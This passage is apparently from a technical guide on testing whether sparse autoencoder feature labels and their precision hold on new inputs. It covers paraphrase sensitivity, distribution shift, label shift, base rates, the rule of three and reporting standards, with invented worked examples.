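Changing the wording can also turn a feature off. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score and keep only the k highest. A feature can turn off while its own score hardly changes, because other features have overtaken it. In one case, a feature ranked 128th in an SAE that kept 128. When the researchers replaced the sentence with a paraphrase with the same meaning, the feature fell to 155th and turned off.

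In a small SAE for GPT-2 with k set to 32, features that fired on 0.5 to 5% of inputs stayed on for 65% of paraphrases. In an SAE four times as wide with k set to 128, such features stayed on for 58.5% of paraphrases, and for 46.7% on a separate collection of texts. Features that fired on at least half of inputs stayed on for more than 95% of paraphrases in both SAEs.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the width and k separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rarer features' average from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the width made little difference. The SAE's reconstructions became more accurate over the same range of k. A higher k also makes features with weaker scores active, and the scores near the cut-off are so close that a small shift can reorder them. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest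 from it.

The size of the problem varies between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rarer features stayed on for 93% of paraphrases even with k at 128. The test also used the average of a text's token activations, although the SAEs were trained on single tokens, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary use on tokens. Some features also represent wording, so a feature for the word "Hates" should turn off when someone rewrites the sentence with "dislikes".

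Paraphrasing is an easy way to test any label that names a meaning. The researcher collects texts from the new source that contain the concept, whether or not they activate the feature, and has a language model rewrite each in several ways. After someone checks that the rewrites keep the meaning, the researcher counts how often the feature fires on the originals and on the rewrites. If it often fails to fire on both, the new source is the likely problem. If it fails mainly on the rewrites, the label should probably describe particular wording instead of a meaning. The researcher can also check which other features fire on the missed texts, since one of them may have absorbed part of the concept.

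### When the SAE no longer fits the activations

An SAE is a simplified stand-in for a model's activations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied how such stand-ins behave on new inputs. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets, then simplified the layer that finds the matching bracket by keeping only the few strongest dimensions of the vectors that determine where it attends.

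With four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original on nearly every prediction when the pattern of brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions, so anyone relying on it would have expected errors that the original doesn't make. Another simplification, which forced the layer to attend to a single earlier token, matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Relying on it would have led to overconfidence in the original.

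The researchers found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head that helps to copy earlier words, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it was not trained on. These percentages do not apply to SAEs, because the models were small and none of the simplifications was an SAE. But a likely reason for the gaps does apply to SAEs, which is that a method that keeps what varies most in familiar data can discard something that matters elsewhere.

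Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this mismatch for SAEs directly. They find the r directions that carry most of the activation on the new inputs and compare them with the r main directions of the SAE's dictionary:

gap = ‖P(new inputs) − P(dictionary)‖

Each P is a matrix that keeps the part of an activation lying along the r directions and removes the rest. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero when both sets of directions span the same space. Lim and colleagues proved that the extra activation lost by using the dictionary's directions, rather than the best r for the new inputs, lies between two fixed multiples of the gap squared. (The proof requires the last direction included to carry strictly more than the next one.)

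They also replaced the activations of GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much this changed the model's cross-entropy. The change was 0.019 on web text published after the model was trained, 0.009 on financial filings and 0.041 on prompts designed to induce false statements. The order was the same for Pythia 1.4B. Financial filings look the most specialised to a human reader but produced the smallest change, so judging by eye is not a safe way to decide which inputs are off-distribution for an SAE.

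Lim and colleagues address this by adjusting the dictionary's directions using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new inputs. The adjustment takes a few seconds for the smaller models, and it cut the change in cross-entropy from 0.041 to 0.002 for GPT-2 on the misleading prompts. But every feature still fires on exactly the same inputs, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate don't change. Because the features' directions have moved, any claim about what they do to the output needs checking again.

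Even misspellings can disrupt an SAE. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer and its SAEs on simple stories without typos. When they put one typo in every word of a story, nearly 30% more features fired in one of the middle layers, and reconstruction error rose. They call the additional features spurious, though they counted them without interpreting them. Still, typos seem unlikely to add meaning to a children's story. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos also increased the number of active features in an SAE trained on chat logs.

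A common test for this failure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = sum of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ sum of ‖x − average x‖²

Here x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU above 1 means the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses FVU with image models to decide whether SAE features are reliable enough for steering, and does not steer when the FVU is too high. The test needs no labels or judge. A researcher can compare the FVU on the new inputs with the FVU on held-out text of the kind used to train the SAE.

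A low FVU does not show that any particular label is correct. The TopK SAEs with the most accurate reconstructions had the least reliable rare features, and feature drift can change which features fire while the reconstruction stays good. If the FVU is high, the old labels need to be checked on the new inputs before anyone relies on them. Some may still be correct, since one feature may still detect its concept when the SAE reconstructs everything else badly.

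### Keeping, narrowing or withdrawing a label

Suppose a researcher used web text to label a feature "medication doses" and now wants to use it elsewhere. The figures in this example are invented.

| Inputs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | FVU | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.20 | |
| Nurses' notes | 84% | 2% | 42 | 0.22 | Keep the label |
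| Dictated notes, with numbers as words | 15% | 1% | 15 | 0.22 | Narrow it |
| Warehouse stock lists | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.21 | Withdraw it here |
| Badly scanned leaflets | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.85 | Suspend it |

In the dictated notes, the feature firing is still good evidence of a dose, but the feature staying off is only very weak evidence that there is no dose. Staying off multiplies the odds of a dose by 0.10 on the original text (the miss rate divided by the share of texts without a dose that leave the feature off) and by 0.86 in the dictated notes. The researcher should narrow the label to "doses written in figures" and test it on fresh notes.

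On stock lists, a firing barely changes the odds of a medication dose, so the label "medication doses" is useless there. Whether to drop it on all inputs depends on the alternative labels. "Numbers followed by units" would explain the firings on stock lists. If it also predicts the firings on web text at least as well as "medication doses" does, it should replace the old label on all inputs. If it does worse on web text, because the feature doesn't fire on most other quantities there, the old label can stay, with stock lists as a stated exception.

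On the scanned leaflets, the label has poor rates and the SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is four times its value on the original inputs. The researcher should try an SAE trained on text like the leaflets before rewriting the label, since the fault may affect every feature in the dictionary.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers make a similar distinction on familiar inputs. It sorts features into those with good labels, those whose labels omit shared wording or a shared context, and those where the SAE itself is at fault, either because a feature fires on unrelated texts or because two features divide one concept arbitrarily. A better label can fix an omission but not an incoherent feature. The tool relies partly on agreement between labels from several language models, which would not expose a dataset-level label if all the models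 were given examples from the same corpus. For example, given the Quora questions for neuron 221, they would probably all have produced the label "song meanings".

One additional corpus is also a weak test. In the BERT study, only about a fifth of the neuron and token pairs with a steady trend on both Quora and the novels had one in all four collections. Researchers should therefore test a label meant to hold generally on several sources that differ in subject and style. A researcher who can test only one source should choose the inputs on which the label will be used. If the label fails on a fresh sample of the text used to produce it, the researcher should withdraw it without further testing.

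## Carrying a selectivity figure to other inputs and reporting it

A label that survives such tests still has a precision measured on one set of inputs. People can't directly quote that precision for other inputs, because it depends on how common the concept is. They can sometimes carry over the likelihood ratio and use it to work out a new precision.

1. Calculate the likelihood ratio on the original inputs, by dividing the odds after a firing by the odds before it.
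2. Find the concept's base rate in the new inputs and convert it to odds.
3. Multiply the new odds by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back to a probability.

With L for the likelihood ratio and p for the new base rate, this comes to

new precision = L × p ÷ (L × p + 1 − p)

The Arabic-script feature had a likelihood ratio of about 3,300 on the Pile, or about 38,000 if only activations above 5 count as firings.

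| Arabic share of tokens | Precision, any firing | Precision, activation above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.13% (the Pile) | 81% | 98% |
| 0.001% | 3% | 27% |

In text where one token in 100,000 is Arabic, about 97 of every 100 firings would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 5 helps a lot, but the feature then misses more of the Arabic. Because the published 98% is rounded, the 27% could be anywhere from 23% to 33%.

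Precision is 50% when the odds that a token is of the target kind, before seeing whether the feature fires, are 1 to L, where L is the likelihood ratio. Most firings of the Arabic feature are therefore correct only in text where more than about one token in 3,300 is Arabic.

### A test on real data

The conversion is simple arithmetic, and Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how much it matters in a real case. Their detector scanned the prices of US stock-index futures for sudden moves and listed each one as the market's reaction to an economic announcement. They could check every listed move against the official announcement dates. They ran the detector on three sets of candidate dates.

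| Candidate dates | Number | Share with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the precision on the meetings and the Fridays gives an estimate of 95.5% for the business days. Bayes' rule gave 17.7%, very close to the actual precision. But that calculation used the hit rate from the business days themselves and a false-alarm rate derived from the detector's formula, so it did not test whether rates measured on one set of dates hold on another.

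The published counts allow a stricter test. On the first Fridays, the detector accepted 111 of about 164 dates with an announcement and 11 of about 36 without one, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. With a base rate of 10.5%, this ratio predicts a precision of 21% on the business days. The prediction is good, but 36 dates are few for estimating a false-alarm rate.

The Federal Reserve meetings could not have supplied a likelihood ratio, because every meeting had an announcement and the detector had no chance to raise a false alarm. The detector scored perfectly on the meetings even though a mistake in its threshold made it accept about 36% of random price movements. Testing a feature only on texts that contain its concept likewise can't show how often it activates on texts that don't.

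### The assumption behind the conversion

The conversion is safe if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay fixed and only the concept's frequency changes. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift, or prior probability shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, write it as

p(x | y) = q(x | y)

Here x is an input, y records whether the concept is present, p is the original distribution and q is the new one. Inputs with the concept must be distributed the same way under q as under p, and so must inputs without it. Because the feature's activation depends only on the input, its hit rate and false-alarm rate then stay the same.

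Lipton and colleagues consider this a strong assumption but a reasonable one in medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak of pneumonia increases the number of patients who have it but may not change how it looks on an X-ray. The assumption is harder to defend for text, because two collections seldom differ only in how much Arabic they contain. One may also have more computer code, more French or more badly scanned pages.

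If label shift does hold, nobody has to label the new inputs to find the base rate. The equation for the firing rate has only one unknown left, and rearranging it gives

base rate = (firing rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For a feature with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a firing rate of 5.45% on the new inputs implies a base rate of 5%. Lipton and colleagues proved that such estimates approach the true value as the samples grow, if the hit rate and false-alarm rate differ.

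For rare concepts, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the Arabic feature's hit rate is about 68%, its false-alarm rate is about 0.02%. In text with 0.001% Arabic, false firings would outnumber true ones by about 30 to 1, so a 4% relative error in the false-alarm rate would change the estimate by more than the Arabic's entire contribution.

### When the other text changes

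The false-alarm rate depends on the mix of texts that lack the concept, and that mix can change while the concept stays equally common. Suppose a feature labelled "threats of violence" fires on 80% of texts that contain a threat. Among texts without one, it fires on 5% of those about video games, where players talk about killing each other, and on 0.01% of the rest. Threats occur in 0.5% of texts in each of two collections, but texts about video games make up 0.1% of the threat-free texts in one and 10% in the other.

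| In a million texts | Little game talk | Much game talk |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a threat | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Firings on them | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Game texts without a threat | 995 | 99,500 |
| Firings on them | 50 | 4,975 |
| Other texts without a threat | 994,005 | 895,500 |
| Firings on them | 99 | 90 |
| Precision | 96% | 44% |

The likelihood ratio falls from about 5,300 to about 160. An analyst who carried over the old ratio would still expect 96% precision, since the base rate is the same.

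Estimating the base rate from the firing rate would make matters worse. The firing rate rises from 0.41% to 0.91%, and the formula for label shift treats the whole increase as additional threats. It gives a base rate of 1.1%, which converts to a precision of 98%. The analyst would conclude that the feature had become more reliable, even though most of its firings were now wrong.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

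Doctors have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Variation in a test's performance between groups of patients is now called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that few markers are specific to one disease, so conditions similar to the target disease cause false positives. For example, a blood marker that helps to diagnose heart failure can also be raised in kidney failure.

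They give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first study's figures, and a 50% chance according to the second's. The orthopaedic patients are easy negatives, as recipes would be for the threat feature.

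Real differences can be large. For an exercise test for coronary artery disease, the likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with a higher one. But a review of 23 meta-analyses, which Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in only about one in three.

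The hit rate can also change. A pregnancy test would detect a larger share of pregnancies at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some of the pregnant women would be in their first weeks. Likewise, a threat feature may catch explicit threats in crime novels but miss veiled ones in private messages. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that such changes in sensitivity are often overlooked and are reported much less often than changes in specificity.

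The conversion needs only the ratio of the two rates, so it can still hold when both rates change. Elie and Coste (2008) analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* and found that the woman's age affected the test's sensitivity or specificity but not its likelihood ratios. Similarly, if a feature's hit rate and false-alarm rate both halve on new inputs, the feature misses more, but its precision at a given base rate is unchanged.

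### Measuring each kind of text separately

One remedy is to measure the false-alarm rate for each kind of text and then weight the results by the new mix:

false-alarm rate = share of kind 1 × rate on kind 1 + share of kind 2 × rate on kind 2 + …

The shares are fractions of the inputs without the concept. The same method gives the hit rate from the kinds of text that contain the concept. Suppose a gaming company wants to use the threat feature on its chat service, where 40% of threat-free messages are about games and 0.05% of all messages contain a threat. The false-alarm rate there should be 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2%. With a hit rate of 80%, the likelihood ratio is 40 and the precision is 2%. Carrying over the old ratio of 5,300 would have given a precision of 73%.

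This requires a weaker assumption than label shift, because only the rates within each kind of text have to stay fixed. But the researcher has to identify the kinds first. Dent and colleagues list some of the web material that language identifiers misclassify, including emoji, garbled PDFs, words with a space between every letter, and boilerplate in mixed scripts. A researcher who hasn't thought of garbled PDFs will count them as ordinary text, and the reweighted figure will be wrong wherever they are common.

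### Reading a sample of firings

The most reliable remedy is to run the feature on the new inputs, draw a random sample of its firings and check whether the concept is present. This measures precision directly, without assuming that any rate has carried over. It can also take little effort. In the collection with much game talk, a reader who checked 50 firings would find about 22 real threats, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 31 to 58%. That interval is too wide for fine comparisons, but it is well below 96%.

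The sample also gives a safer estimate of the base rate:

base rate = firing rate × precision ÷ hit rate

For the same collection, 0.91% × 44% ÷ 80% gives the correct 0.5%, whereas the formula using the old false-alarm rate gave 1.1%. Only the hit rate still comes from the original inputs, and a sample of firings cannot be used to check it.

### When no false alarm turns up

Sometimes a feature raises no false alarm at all on the inputs tested. The false-alarm rate may still be above zero, and a simple rule gives an upper limit. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result one time in twenty satisfies

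(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The rule is accurate enough even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The results were compatible with risks from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

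For rare concepts, the rule requires very large samples. In the example of 10 million messages a day, half the alarms would be true at a false-alarm rate of nine in a million. Showing that the rate is below that level takes about 330,000 independent messages without a false alarm. Only the messages that activate the feature need to be read, because a message on which the feature stays off cannot be a false alarm.

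The limit applies only to the population the sample came from. If a third of a million ordinary messages produced no false alarms, the gaming company would learn very little from that about messages between players.

### Why tokens from one document are not independent

The rule also requires n *independent* inputs, and a million tokens usually provide far fewer than a million independent observations, partly because a document tends to stay on one topic. If an article is about a video game, most of its paragraphs are too, so a feature that misfires on one of them has many chances to misfire again.

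The other reason is that a transformer computes its activations at each token partly from the tokens before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after an individual SAE feature fired, the model's activations at later tokens still leaned towards that feature's direction. The effect lasted longer in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so it depends partly on the document as a whole.

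A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If each document supplies m tokens and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same document, then for estimating a rate

effective sample size = number of tokens ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In a sample of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, even a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same document reduces the million tokens to the equivalent of about 20,000 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, the equivalent is 1,000, one for each document.

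Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the loss on tests for language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. This correction needs plenty of data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard intervals fail on small samples of grouped questions and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better.

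When there are no false alarms, their correlation can't be estimated, so the safe choice is to let n be the number of documents. This gives an upper limit on the share of documents with at least one false alarm. If the documents are equally long, the share of tokens with a false alarm can't be higher than that. For the 1,000 documents, the limit is 0.3%, compared with 0.0003% if all million tokens were independent. Taking ten tokens from each of 100,000 documents gives the same number of tokens but lowers the safe limit to 0.003%.

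The same applies to messages from one user or steps in one agent session. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point about computer-network traffic, where thousands of records can come from a few sessions. Researchers have to state the number of independent observations separately, because a table of total hits and false alarms does not show it.

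### What to report

Medical researchers have a standard form for reporting such studies, the EQUATOR Network's *STARD reporting checklist*. It covers the test's cut-off and whether the researchers fixed it in advance, the other illnesses found among people without the target condition, a table of test results against true diagnoses, and the uncertainty of each estimate. Sounderajah et al. (2025) published a version for diagnostic tests that use AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline*. Even so, the usual definition of sensitivity refers to "individuals who have the disease" without specifying which population they come from, as *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out.

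A form for a network feature could be short:

- the model, layer and dictionary, with their versions
- the definition of the concept, and who judged whether it was present
- the source and date of the inputs, and whether the unit is a token, a message or a document
- the activation threshold, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- the base rate, and how they estimated it
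- the hit rate, and the number of positive examples behind it
- the false-alarm rate for each kind of text, with the share of each kind
- the sample size, counted in documents or users as well as in tokens

As an example, suppose the threat feature comes from layer 20 of a chat model, the unit is a message or a short passage, and the researchers set the activation threshold at 2 beforehand. They defined a threat as a statement that the writer intends to hurt a real person, and two people judged each text. All the figures are invented.

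| | Pretraining text | Deployment traffic | Probe set | Searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Web pages | One month of the gaming company's chats | Texts by the researchers | Texts by a language model told to find false alarms |
| Sample | 1 million passages, one per page | 1 million messages, one per user | 500 threats and 500 lines of game talk | 60 texts without threats |
| Base rate | 0.5% | 0.05% | 50%, by design | None |
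| Hit rate | 80% (320 of 400) | 60% (60 of 100) | 92% (460 of 500) | Not measured |
| False alarms, game talk | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9 of 60 texts, not a rate |
| False alarms, other text | 0.01% | 0.01% | Not measured | As above |
| Game talk among threat-free texts | 0.1% | 40% | 100%, by design | Not applicable |
| Precision | 96% | 1.5% | 94%, by design | Not applicable |
| Verdict | A firing nearly always means a threat | A firing nearly always means game talk | The feature distinguishes threats from game talk | "Fires only on threats" is false |

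Each measured precision comes from reading 400 random firings. On the web pages, 385 were threats (95% interval 94 to 98%). In the company's chats, 6 were threats (95% interval 0.7 to 3%).

Reweighting by kind of text had predicted 2% for the chats. The rest of the gap comes from the hit rate, which is lower in the chats because players abbreviate their threats. The 100 threats used to measure it came from users' complaints, and people may be more likely to report blatant threats than veiled ones, so the true hit rate could be even lower.

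The probe set can also show what the feature does. If removing the feature lowered the model's refusal rate on threats from 90% to 55%, the feature would have a role in those refusals, even if few of its firings in the company's chats were on threats.

As a first filter, the feature would pass about 20,000 of the month's million messages to a slower detector. Those messages would include about 300 of the 500 threats, and the other 200 would not reach the detector.
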